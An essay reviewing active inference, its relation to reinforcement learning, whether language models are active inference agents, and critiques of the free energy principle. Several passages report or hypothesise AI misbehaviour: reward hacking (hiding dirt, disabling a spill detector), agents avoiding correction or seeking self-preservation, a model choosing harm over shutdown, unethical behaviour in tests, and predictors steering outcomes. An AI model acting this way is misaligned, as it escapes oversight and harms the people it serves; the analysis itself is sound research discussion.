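The maximiser always produces the first outcome, while the matching agent produces it 80% of the time. By the matching agent's standard, always producing this preferred outcome is as bad as choosing an outcome by coin toss.

The divergence equals the negative evidence minus the entropy of the outcomes, so the matching agent benefits from varied outcomes. When outcomes depend on a hidden state, part of their entropy is the information they give about that state. A divergence objective therefore contains an information term, which an evidence objective lacks.

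Control as inference gave the same 80% in the earlier example because it also rewards random choice among actions, and only one action led to each outcome. If two actions led to the first outcome, control as inference would produce it 89% of the time, while an agent that matches outcomes would still produce it 80% of the time.

A standard active inference agent does not always match its preferences either, because matching depends on how it turns scores into actions. It gives each plan a score G, here 0.22 and 1.61. If it chooses at random in proportion to e^−G, it produces the first outcome 80% of the time, which matches its preferences. If it always takes the plan with the lower score, it produces the first outcome every time.

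The designer has to know which interpretation the agent will use. Matching suits a playlist meant to be 80% familiar songs and 20% new ones, but it would be wrong for an ambulance service, because a preference of 0.2 for arriving late would make the agent aim to arrive late one time in five. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether to express preferences as a desired distribution at all, since control as inference works without one.

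### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent takes the actions that earn the most reward. They turn a reward R into a preference:

preference for state s = exp( β R(s) ) / Σ exp( β R(s′) )

The sum is over all states, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. With rewards of 0 and −1.386, a β of 1 gives preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Raising β to 5 gives 0.999 and 0.001, so even an agent that reaches states in proportion to its preferences will nearly always earn the higher reward. As β grows without limit, the preferences for all but the highest-reward states approach zero, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for reward, the agent prefers the one that keeps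 a wider range of future states possible.

Da Costa and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world. They prove that, even then, the standard method is optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. To plan optimally over more steps, the agent has to take its own later choices into account.

Fixed sequences of actions leave out the choices an agent makes in response to later observations, which is why the planner that scored such sequences did worst in Nuijten and colleagues' maze. Sophisticated inference, which includes those choices in its planning, is optimal over any finite number of steps. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the limit it is the same as backward induction, the technique that inductive planning adapts.

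Someone who wants only to maximise a known reward therefore gains nothing in principle from active inference. Any practical gain must come from learning faster when the rewards or the workings of the world are unknown.

### Learning games from little experience

AXIOM (2025), an agent built by Conor Heins and colleagues at VERSES and other institutions, is the most direct recent test of this. It contains no neural networks. The agent divides each image into objects and describes their movement as a series of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. It adds components to its model when the existing ones cannot explain what it sees, and every 500 frames it tries to merge similar ones.

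The researchers designed ten simple video games with single-coloured objects and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free reinforcement learning agent, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural network model of the world. They also tested AXIOM without the information term. The table gives the average total reward for six of the games, over ten runs each.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
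|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM has a large lead in Hunt, Gold, Explode and Fruits. The paper's own results show it behind both rivals in Drive and Cross, although the paper states that AXIOM equals or beats them in every game.

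The information term does not explain AXIOM's success. Without it, the average score was higher in eight of the ten games, although most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The AXIOM paper explains that the term can draw the agent towards states that are informative but carry a penalty. Merging components mattered much more in some games. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

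AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit these games. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions and have not yet applied the method to more complex games such as Minecraft. BBF and DreamerV3 also improved with more practice in the games where they had seemed no better than chance.

AXIOM's model has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates in about 18 milliseconds, while BBF takes 135. But planning adds 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, so AXIOM is slower overall than BBF, which doesn't plan.

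The arcade agent that Friston and colleagues trained without gradients gives less evidence about relative efficiency, because they tested no reinforcement learning agent on the same game. The count of roughly 170 training games includes only games of random play that contained a reward, so the method may need considerably more play than that figure suggests. When the researchers stopped this stage of training early, with paths between 32 goal states instead of 64, the agent missed the ball after about 200 frames and kept making occasional mistakes.

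The method can use only transitions that it has seen. Distance and motion aren't built into it, so learning that a ball moves from one square to the next doesn't help it predict the same movement elsewhere on the screen. Friston and colleagues also think it highly unlikely that the method would ever learn chess, because it looks for cycles in which the agent can keep returning to its goals, and a game of chess ends at checkmate.

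### Deciding when to ask a question

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, published in August 2026, apply expected free energy to a narrower problem. An AI assistant given an incomplete request can either guess what the user wants or spend time and tokens finding out. When the agent's only aim is to reduce its uncertainty, it should ask a question if

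expected information gain > λ × cost of asking

where λ is the value the designer puts on each unit of cost.

They first tested seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a version of Twenty Questions. Each model had to identify one hidden item in a table of 25 to 300 items by asking about one attribute at a time. An exact planner calculated the smallest average number of questions needed. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than this minimum. They did not use the active inference rule, so the test measures only how much room there is for improvement.

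A second experiment did use a version of the rule. The assistant had to write a product description without knowing the user's preferred format, length and tone. Each had two equally likely options, so asking about one would resolve one bit of uncertainty. The first question cost 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. The researchers multiplied the uncertainty about format by 1, length by 0.6 and tone by 0.25, then divided by the cost. The best threshold in training was 0.01:

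| Question | Weighted uncertainty per token | Ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 / 24 = 0.042 | Yes |
| Length | 0.6 / 48 = 0.013 | Yes |
| Tone | 0.25 / 72 = 0.003 | No |

On only 24 new tasks, nine of the descriptions (37.5%) passed an automatic check, compared with one (4%) when the assistant asked no questions. Average token use rose from about 112 to 219.

The check covered format and length but not tone. The assistant could therefore tell from its weights, which the researchers chose, which questions would affect its score. The experiment shows that a few relevant questions can help, but an assistant using an ordinary cost-benefit rule with the same weights would have asked the same ones. Dutta and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They offer active inference as a convenient way to design the part of an agent that gathers information, and say they do not regard it as a rival to reinforcement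 learning.

### Does stating preferences replace stating rewards?

Reinforcement learning agents can exploit badly chosen rewards. An agent that earns points for a clean-looking room might hide the dirt. Designers try to prevent this by adjusting the reward, but they can't foresee every way to exploit it. In August 2025, Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, published two papers arguing that active inference can solve this problem.

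*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes combining a language model's knowledge of the world with active inference's method of choosing actions. An internal drive to minimise free energy would replace rewards that people have to keep adjusting. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also points out that active inference needs no separate reward function. However, it needs preferences in place of one.

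Wen's main example is an imaginary laboratory assistant running an enzyme test. An indicator turns yellow, which means the solution has become too acidic. Wen argues that a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for finishing efficiently might quickly add a strong base and cause a dangerous splash. The active inference agent would measure the acidity first and then add the base slowly.

But Wen gives the second agent five written preferences with numerical weights: keeping corrosive chemicals off the bench and the researcher (0.95), preserving the enzyme (0.90), finishing within 30 minutes (0.85), avoiding waste (0.80) and keeping a detailed log (0.75). The first agent has only an instruction to be efficient, so the comparison is between a detailed goal and a crude one.

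Wen also gives illustrative scores for how well each plan fits the preferences: 0.95 for measuring first, 0.9 for asking a person, 0.7 for adding the base at once and 0.6 for starting again. A reward maximiser that used these scores as its reward would also measure first, even without an information term. The careful behaviour in this example comes from preferences that somebody had to write.

The formula used by Da Costa and colleagues can also be inverted to recover the reward, apart from a constant, by taking the logarithm of a preference and dividing by β. Any mistake in a reward can therefore reappear as a mistake in a preference. If the assistant prefers the observation "the spill detector is silent", it can satisfy that preference by switching the detector off. A preference for the state "the bench is dry" removes this incentive, provided the agent knows that a switched-off detector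 gives no information about the bench. But a designer can do the same in reinforcement learning by basing the reward on the agent's estimate of the bench's state.

A designer who expresses preferences as a probability distribution still has to foresee hazards. Suppose the designer gives "test finished safely" a preference of 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 equally among ten outcomes that nobody has considered. The agent will avoid all ten, but it will avoid a leak of toxic fumes only as strongly as a harmless change in the solution's colour, unless the designer thinks of both outcomes and gives them different preferences.

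Wen's second paper adds that minimising surprise makes an agent naturally averse to risk. But the information term can make it take risks. Suppose the assistant has a preference of 0.99 for no spill and 0.01 for a spill. It can work safely, or it can take a 10% risk of a spill to learn the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. If it has equal preferences for hearing yes, hearing no and hearing nothing, the risk adds 0.1 × ln(0.99/0.01) = 0.46 to the score and the information subtracts 0.69. The agent takes the risk because that option has the lower score.

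Lowering the preference for a spill to 0.0001 raises the penalty for the risk to 0.92, and the agent then works safely. But the designer is then choosing how heavily to penalise a spill, which amounts to reward engineering. Torresan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their grid experiments.

In the second paper, *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Wen concedes that the numerical preferences in ordinary active inference models can be as hard to interpret as a neural network's weights. Wen proposes an agent that would instead store its beliefs and preferences as separate sentences in plain language, so that people could read its goals. Agents at higher levels would pass preferences down to those at lower levels, with human values at the top.

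This would make it easier to inspect and correct the instructions an agent has received, but it would not show that they determine what the agent does. A language model would still interpret the instructions, predict each plan's results and rank the plans, and its weights would be no easier to read. Wen acknowledges that a model could learn to produce "safe-sounding" statements that have little to do with its behaviour.

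The framework is also untested. Wen proposes trying it on a set of abstract visual puzzles and measuring how well the agents respond to human correction. The argument that the agents will accept correction relies on their drive to minimise surprise, but an agent with fixed preferences can also reduce its expected free energy by avoiding corrections that would make its preferred outcomes less likely.

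Wen expects that, as the system evolves, its agents may learn to budget and bargain for resources and to preserve themselves. Wen therefore asks researchers to look for survival strategies in agents that face replacement. As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to state such goals as extensions of the preferences they were given. This works only if agents report the goals they acquire.

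## Are large language models active inference agents?

Wen wants to build an active inference agent around a language model. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that ordinary language models are already close to being such agents. A model like GPT has a generative model of text, and its writing changes the world. In their view, it falls short mainly because it barely perceives the effects of what it writes. They expect developers to close this gap and predict that language models will then become more self-aware and develop a drive to make the world fit their predictions.

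### Text as sensation and action

Kulveit and colleagues compare pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, to perception, with the training texts as the model's sensory input. People write about the world, so a model that predicts their writing well should learn a good deal about the world. Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence that language models form internal models of the world, and they count it against the view that a system trained on next-word prediction can never learn more than surface patterns.

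They also use this comparison to explain why language models present falsehoods as fact. A person whose only sense was hearing might overhear conversations that jumped every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If one speaker described a woman drawing her sword, the listener couldn't tell whether this was history, a fantasy tale or a video game. Someone who learned about the world this way would find invented worlds as real as the actual one. A language model's own words also become part of the text it continues, so it may later treat its own invention as evidence.

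A language model's outputs are the active states of its Markov blanket. People publish text it writes, carry out plans it suggests and adopt its way of explaining things. Other software also uses its output. Some of the results reach the web, where developers collect training text for the next model.

In 2023, this route was slow, because developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues described three ways to tighten the loop, starting with the loosest:

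- Developers train new models on web text that includes the output of earlier models.
- They fine-tune new versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- They update a model continuously, using its outputs and the users' responses.

The prediction about self-awareness rests on the idea that acting helps a system find itself in its own input. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview, Kulveit compares a language model to someone who sees a building only through hundreds of security cameras. He says the quickest way for this person to identify themselves on the screens is to wave. Filan, the interviewer, replies that they could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit accepts that other methods exist but expects them to be slower and less reliable.

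Kulveit also mentions that language models from other companies often call themselves ChatGPT. He would expect this if they learned what a chatbot is from web text about ChatGPT. The mistake suggests that traces of earlier models reach later ones, but it is poor evidence of growing self-awareness, because these models misidentify themselves.

### Grounding, stakes and beliefs

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, distinguish language models more sharply from living things. They point out that a language model can't choose what to read or direct its own learning, and conclude that such models "have no intentions". Animals learn by acting and also sense the state of their own bodies, so their models of the world include what is good or bad for them. Replying to an earlier paper in which Pezzulo and his co-authors made a similar argument, Kulveit and colleagues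 said that the difference is not fundamental and may mostly disappear as the loop between action and observation tightens.

The argument combines a claim about understanding with a claim about having something at stake. On understanding, *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants recognised the same actions when an experimenter in similar mittens performed them. Acting helped these infants learn, but the experiment doesn't show that a system with far more text than any infant couldn't learn the same things another way. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that it might, but suspect that learning only from human data would limit a system to what people already know. Di Paolo and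 colleagues also call current language models passive learners, but don't rule out that such systems could one day achieve understanding or agency.

The claim about stakes is harder to answer. An animal dies if its temperature drifts too far, and a language model regulates nothing comparable. But active inference doesn't require such stakes. The simulated rat in the maze had a preference for food, but it was only a set of probability tables and came to no harm if it missed the food. If a goal requires a body that can fail, most of the agents that active inference researchers have simulated have no goals either.

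A more technical objection is that a language model may lack the kind of beliefs that active inference requires. An active inference agent chooses its actions using internal states that encode probabilities for hidden causes, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for the next token. Suppose a language model continuing a weather report assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "storm" and "sunshine". The same output could come from internal activity that represents the weather as uncertain or from activity that encodes only which words tend to follow which.

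The evidence for internal world models makes it more plausible that language models have beliefs about hidden causes, but it doesn't show that they choose words by predicting the effects of those words. A researcher would have to establish both before calling a language model an active inference agent in the full sense.

### Three loops

Filan asks why the loop isn't already closed, since each token a language model writes is added to the text it reads before writing the next one. Kulveit agrees that this closes the loop while the model is running, but he points out that the experience doesn't normally change the model, so the loop usually stays open over longer timescales.

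| Loop | What comes back to the model | How soon | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | Its own words and the user's replies | Seconds to minutes | Usually not |
| Within a task with tools | Results of searches, commands and programs | Seconds to hours | Not in ordinary use, but they do when developers train on such tasks |
| Between model generations | Web text and saved conversations that earlier models influenced | Months or more | Yes |

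In a conversation, a model can ask which city the user lives in and then use the answer. In a task with tools, it can run a program, read the error message and correct the mistake. By 2026, language models routinely work this way, so they do perceive the results of their actions at these two timescales. When developers use reinforcement learning on such tasks, success or failure also changes the model's weights, which makes this case the closest of the three to an animal learning from its own actions.

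The loop is closed only loosely between generations of models. The new model's training text contains effects of the old model's outputs, but they are mixed with everything else people have written, and the new model may have a different design. Kulveit and colleagues say that successive models would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another.

The essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which presents many of the same ideas as the paper, notes that whether the loop is closed depends on the world outside the model. The same weights can answer isolated questions in one product and carry out a long task in another.

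Kulveit thinks the loops that change the weights matter most. A model gets its deepest concepts from pretraining, where it never acts, and he guesses that it will struggle to learn cause and effect properly afterwards, though he calls this highly speculative. But an agent can pursue a goal without changing its weights. The rat in the maze used the same fixed tables throughout as it went to the cue and then to the food. A language model with fixed weights could likewise act as an active inference agent within a single conversation if it chose its words for their effects.

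Predicting text accurately doesn't by itself make a language model choose words that reduce its later prediction errors. Suppose that in the training texts, half of the exercises of a certain kind begin with "alphabet" and list the letters in order, while the other half begin with "digits" and list six random digits. The letters are perfectly predictable, but the digits have a total surprise of 6 × ln 10 ≈ 13.8 nats. An agent that chose its words to reduce its later prediction errors would always write "alphabet". A language model that samples from accurate predictions writes "digits" half the time, matching the training texts.

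A language model's expectations also change with the evidence. If someone interrupts its essay on stone tools with a sentence about bronze, the model will probably continue with the Bronze Age. An agent that wanted the essay to be about stone tools would return to that subject. The model's expectation of stone therefore has the direction of fit of a belief.

### When does a predictor gain by changing the world?

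Pretraining can't reward a language model for steering the text, because people wrote the text beforehand. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes this kind of training, known as teacher forcing, from the way a model generates text. During teacher forcing, the program supplies the true preceding text at every position, whatever the model predicted. A prediction therefore can't make later text easier to predict.

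*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point about supervised learning in general. A system has no incentive to influence the correct answers if they don't depend on its outputs. It does have one if, for example, traders act on its forecast of stock prices before the forecast is scored.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it is meant to predict. Two of the same researchers, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), give everyday examples in a survey. A website that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic draws drivers to the road, which tends to make the forecast wrong.

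Suppose that each morning a website publishes a forecast, p, of the probability that a shop will sell out of flour. Readers who expect a shortage buy more, so the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.6p. The website measures its accuracy by the average squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the shop sells out and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Actual probability of selling out | Average squared error |
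|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Publishing a forecast of 0.25 makes the probability 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model with this property performatively stable, because the data that result from using it give no reason to change it. A forecast of 0 is wrong about the probability but has a smaller error, because it calms buyers and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning.

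In this example steering prevents shortages, but the more accurate forecast can also be one that causes a shortage. If a forecast of 0 left a 30% chance of selling out and a forecast of 1 raised it to 95%, their errors would be 0.30 and 0.05, so the forecast that caused the panic would be more accurate.

Whether a website's forecaster learns to steer outcomes depends on how the website trains it. Suppose the website starts with a forecast of 0 and refits the forecast each month to the previous month's outcomes. The forecast rises to 0.10, then 0.16, then 0.196, and approaches 0.25. Each refit treats the previous month's outcomes as fixed, so it moves the forecast away from the value with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point like this if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss has a suitable shape.

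Now suppose the website uses reinforcement learning. It tries slightly different forecasts, waits until the evening and reinforces those with the smallest errors. This procedure credits each forecast for its own influence, so it would push the forecast towards 0.

Pretraining a new language model on text that earlier models influenced resembles the monthly refit. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produces it. The essay concludes that training will select computations that have made the world's text more like what they produce, but adds that this can happen without the model wanting anything.

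A popular explanation from a human teacher would spread to the next model in the same way as one from an earlier model. The new model gains by predicting text that is now common, and it gains no more if an earlier model caused that text to exist. The loop between generations can therefore spread a model's habits without giving any model a drive to spread them.

A language model might still make self-fulfilling predictions without training that rewards them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that a model trained on historical data has never influenced that data, so its training gave it no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. Its predictions about the future therefore depend on how it generalises. A model asked for next year's stock prices might account for users trading on its answer, and give a forecast that will still be correct after they do.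 For example, it could predict a fall in prices that comes true because the prediction causes a sell-off.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this dangerous because such a model would influence the world towards outcomes that nobody chose, and highly predictable outcomes are often bad for people. One suggested remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. But the model might predict that other AI systems will anticipate its answer and act on it.

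These arguments concern what a capable predictor could do, and the paper includes no experiment in which a model does it. They support the possibility of the drive that Kulveit and colleagues predict, but next-token training doesn't necessarily produce it, even when the effects of earlier models appear in later models' data.

### Where a preference enters

Kulveit agrees in the interview that a language model fresh from pretraining has no equivalent of the fixed predictions that regulate an animal's body temperature. He suggests that later training gives the model some fixed beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a mathematical account of this step.

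In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. A training program then changes the language model so that its answers earn more reward. If reward were all that mattered, the best possible language model would give only the highest-scoring answer, over and over. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

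objective = average reward − β × divergence from the original model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the objective is highest when

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp( reward / β ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

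Suppose the original model gives two answers with equal probability, one answer earns 1 more reward than the other, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. Training multiplies the better answer's odds by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. Without the penalty, its probability would be 100%. If the original model gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the same reward difference would raise this to 7%.

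Korbak and colleagues trace their approach to control as inference, which also treats reward as evidence, and they see active inference as a further generalisation. In their approach, a higher β weakens the preference for reward because it keeps the new model closer to the original, whereas in Da Costa and colleagues' formula a higher β strengthens that preference.

The reward gives the language model a preference that doesn't come from predicting what people usually write. But the model still produces a single set of probabilities that mixes forecast and preference. An answer might have a probability of 88% because the reward raised it to that level or because the original model already gave it 88%, and the model's behaviour alone can't show which.

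If training has reached the optimum, someone who has both models can recover the difference in reward by dividing the new odds by the original odds, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. Here that gives 0.5 × ln 7.39 = 1. This comparison identifies the preference, but it doesn't show that the trained network contains a separate state that represents the preference and guides its choices, as the rat's 0.60 does.

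The formula also describes an ideal result that real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't explain why reward in published experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. They add that a reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, and that language models can exploit its mistakes.

Filan doubts that such training creates anything as deep as an animal's fixed predictions, because people can undo the safety training of a very large model for less than $100. Kulveit replies that a person's basic needs are present from the start and influence everything the person learns, whereas a language model gets its preferences after it has learned most of what it knows.

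*Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves open what kind of system fine-tuning produces. The fine-tuned model may still be a predictor that now predicts what a helpful assistant would write. Or it may have become something that is no longer well described as a predictor, such as a system that seeks reward.

### Goals as predictions about oneself

A 2026 proposal would define a language model's goals without rewards or preferences. It starts from a system that predicts its own behaviour. It defines an action as a prediction that becomes more likely to come true because the system makes it, such as "I will pick up the glass", and a goal as a prediction by the system that depends on its actions to come true.

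On this definition, "I will be hydrated" is a goal for a person who is about to drink. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it will happen whatever the person does. "I will freeze" is not a goal either, because the person could make it happen but doesn't expect to.

The definition leaves out some goals, such as an Olympic medal for a young athlete who dreams of one but doesn't expect to win it. The proposal mentions this example and suggests treating such a goal as a strong built-in bias that other predictions have to fit. Similarly, the agent that went through a door in search of red gave red a probability of only 0.1.

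The definition also includes too much. It would count the pain people expect at the dentist as one of their goals, since they predict the pain and it depends on their going. It would also give a language model that can predict its own answers the goal of using the letter "e", since the model would predict that its next long answer in English will contain the letter, and the answer depends on the model. A better definition would have to separate what a system aims at from what it merely foresees, perhaps based on whether the system would change its actions if they stopped producing that result.

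The proposal draws support from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by researchers at Google DeepMind. The model often wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was artificial, but still behaved unethically. It tended to avoid the bad behaviour when it identified the scenario as a trap, but not when it identified it as a puzzle or a simulation. According to the proposal, the model works out which story it is in and continues that story, whereas an agent with stable preferences would want the same outcome in every setting.

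However, an agent with stable preferences could produce this pattern too. If it wanted to avoid harming real people, it might see nothing wrong with blackmail in a simulation, just as most people see nothing wrong with robbing a bank in a video game.

Self-prediction also leaves a system's behaviour undetermined. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that if a model is convinced it is predicting its own output, almost any output is a correct prediction. Whether the model predicts that it will refuse a request or help with it, acting on the prediction makes it true. Something else has to determine which output it produces, such as training or a description of the model in its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). If the proposal is right, changing this description should change what the model does, even if its instructions about what to achieve stay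 the same.

*The Artificial Self* reports an experiment in which a language model, working as an assistant with a goal, has to choose between a harmful action and a shutdown that would end its chance of achieving the goal. The experiment varied the goal and, separately, the system prompt's description of what the model is. Changing that description affected the model's choices about as much as changing the goal.

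They also asked models which descriptions of themselves they preferred. GPT-5.2 favoured being described as a mechanism or tool, while Claude models generally favoured being described as agents with coherent intentions. These answers may reflect how each company trained its models to talk about themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the models' internal activity represents.

The effect on harmful choices is more informative, but a description of an identity can hint at how to behave. A model told that it is a disposable tool might take this as an instruction to accept shutdown. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used a simpler prompt that told each model its true name. This alone restored a large self-preference that the models had shown in an earlier study.

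A name contains no instruction to favour anyone, so instruction-following is a less likely explanation here. But the model may have learned from its training text that a character with that name would speak well of itself. Researchers could distinguish this from a preference of the model's own by asking it to write dialogue for another AI system with the same name and description. If that character made the same choices, the model's ability to predict characters would be enough to explain the result.

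## Does self-organisation through feedback amount to having goals?

In the systems described so far, someone supplied anything like a goal, as a preference, a reward or a description. The free energy principle suggests a more direct argument that networks can have goals, because it applies to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. If that were enough for having goals, a network that organised itself through feedback would have them automatically.

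A network plays a simple video game by taking in the screen image and making a character run left, run right or jump. In every training level, a coin lies at the right-hand end, and a reinforcement learning program gives a reward when the character touches it. After training, engineers freeze the weights. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks on a game like this and then moved the coin. The character often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

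The argument that such a network has goals goes as follows:

1. The network stays distinct from its surroundings.
2. If something stays distinct from its surroundings, its dynamics fit a description on which it minimises free energy.
3. Anything that fits this description acts as if it had a model of its surroundings and preferred some states to others.
4. Anything that acts as if it preferred some states has goals.

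Friston himself doesn't accept the whole argument. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) deny that everything that minimises free energy has goals of the kind people have. The earlier steps of the argument also face serious objections.

### Does the network minimise free energy?

A living cell has to keep working to stay distinct from its surroundings. A trained network lasts because its weights sit in a file that a computer preserves. That may count as persisting, but Friston's derivation makes further assumptions. It treats a system as a point that moves through its possible states, partly at random, and it assumes a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each state no longer changes. The non-random part of the movement then has the form

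f(x) = −Γ ∇S(x) + Q ∇S(x)

where x is the system's state, S(x) is the surprise of that state and ∇S is the direction in which surprise rises fastest. The term with Γ carries the system towards more probable states. The term with Q, the solenoidal flow, carries it round without changing the surprise, like a marble circling inside a bowl at a constant height.

During training, the network has no steady state because its weights keep moving to new values. After training, the weights are fixed, so the principle can apply only to the network's activity as the character plays level after level.

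The derivation also needs a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that Friston's papers define the blanket in two ways. Under the causal definition, the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through the sensory and active states. Under the statistical definition, the inside and outside are independent given those states. Biehl and colleagues prove that a system can satisfy either definition without the other.

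A version of the coin network with a memory shows how this can happen. Suppose that in half of all runs a monster has just walked off the edge of the screen, and that a memory unit stays on in those runs. The network and the game influence each other only through the screen and the controls. But given only the present screen, the probability that a monster is nearby is 0.5, and learning that the memory unit is on raises it to 1. The memory is useful, but it makes the network fail the statistical test, because the probability of "monster nearby and unit on" is 0.5 and a statistical blanket requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

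Newer versions of the principle can avoid this problem by using whole histories. As Beni and Friston put it, internal paths are independent of external paths, given the path of the blanket. This holds for the memory unit because all the past screens and moves determine whether it is on. But it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as the network computes its activity deterministically from its inputs, so a blanket of this kind is no evidence that training gave the network a goal.

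Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the original "free energy lemma", the step that rewrites a system's movement as a reduction in free energy. They add that the divergence between a system's belief and the correct posterior can stop changing without reaching zero. If the divergence stayed constant above zero, the system's free energy would rise and fall exactly as surprise did, even though its belief was always wrong. These criticisms don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, such as the model of the rat in the maze.

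Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They concede that early versions did not state that the principle covers only systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, with few direct influences between their parts. They also accept that the divergence can be arbitrarily large, which they connect with the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their reply keeps the mathematics intact by narrowing the claim, but it also allows a system to count as making inferences while its beliefs are badly wrong.

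In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest candidates, linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly. They tested for two conditions that the derivation needs, a statistical blanket and the absence of solenoidal flow coupling the inside to the outside. Both conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which required the agent and its environment to influence each other symmetrically. Living things rarely have this symmetry with their environments. The coin network doesn't have it either, since a change on the screen affects the network differently from how a button press affects the game.

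Aguilera and colleagues found that the derivation has another problem, even for systems that do qualify. It describes how a system changes on average, given the state of its blanket, and that average can differ from what the system does. A pendulum passes its lowest point equally often in each direction, so its average velocity there is zero, although it never stops there. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point while the average suggests that it is moving away. In weakly coupled systems, the average matched the real behaviour only if there were no random disturbances and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, which excludes the actions that the theory is meant to explain.

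Two comments defend the principle. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that the absence of solenoidal coupling is not a strict sign that something is a system, so the rarity of that absence weakens the principle less than it seems to. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a Markov blanket approaches 1 as systems gain dimensions. A network with millions of units might then have one after all. But this work counts "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is little evidence of goals.

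### Where is the network's boundary?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to treating a statistical boundary as a real one. They explain Pearl's original concept of a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of the movement in this model consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement when a neighbour phones to report the alarm. The four separate the movement from the phone call statistically, but they don't form a real boundary around it.

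Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a scientist reason with a model, from "Friston blankets", which would mark the real edge of something that makes inferences itself. They argue that supporters of the free energy principle can either use Pearl's concept, which is harmless but settles nothing about minds, or treat a blanket as a real boundary, which requires further premises. Any conclusions about minds would then depend mostly on those premises.

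An engineer could draw a Markov blanket around the whole coin network, with the screen as its senses and the controls as its actions. The mathematics also allows a blanket around the network and the character together or, if the network is a simple stack of layers, around a single layer. If having a blanket were enough for having goals, every middle layer in such a stack would have goals of its own.

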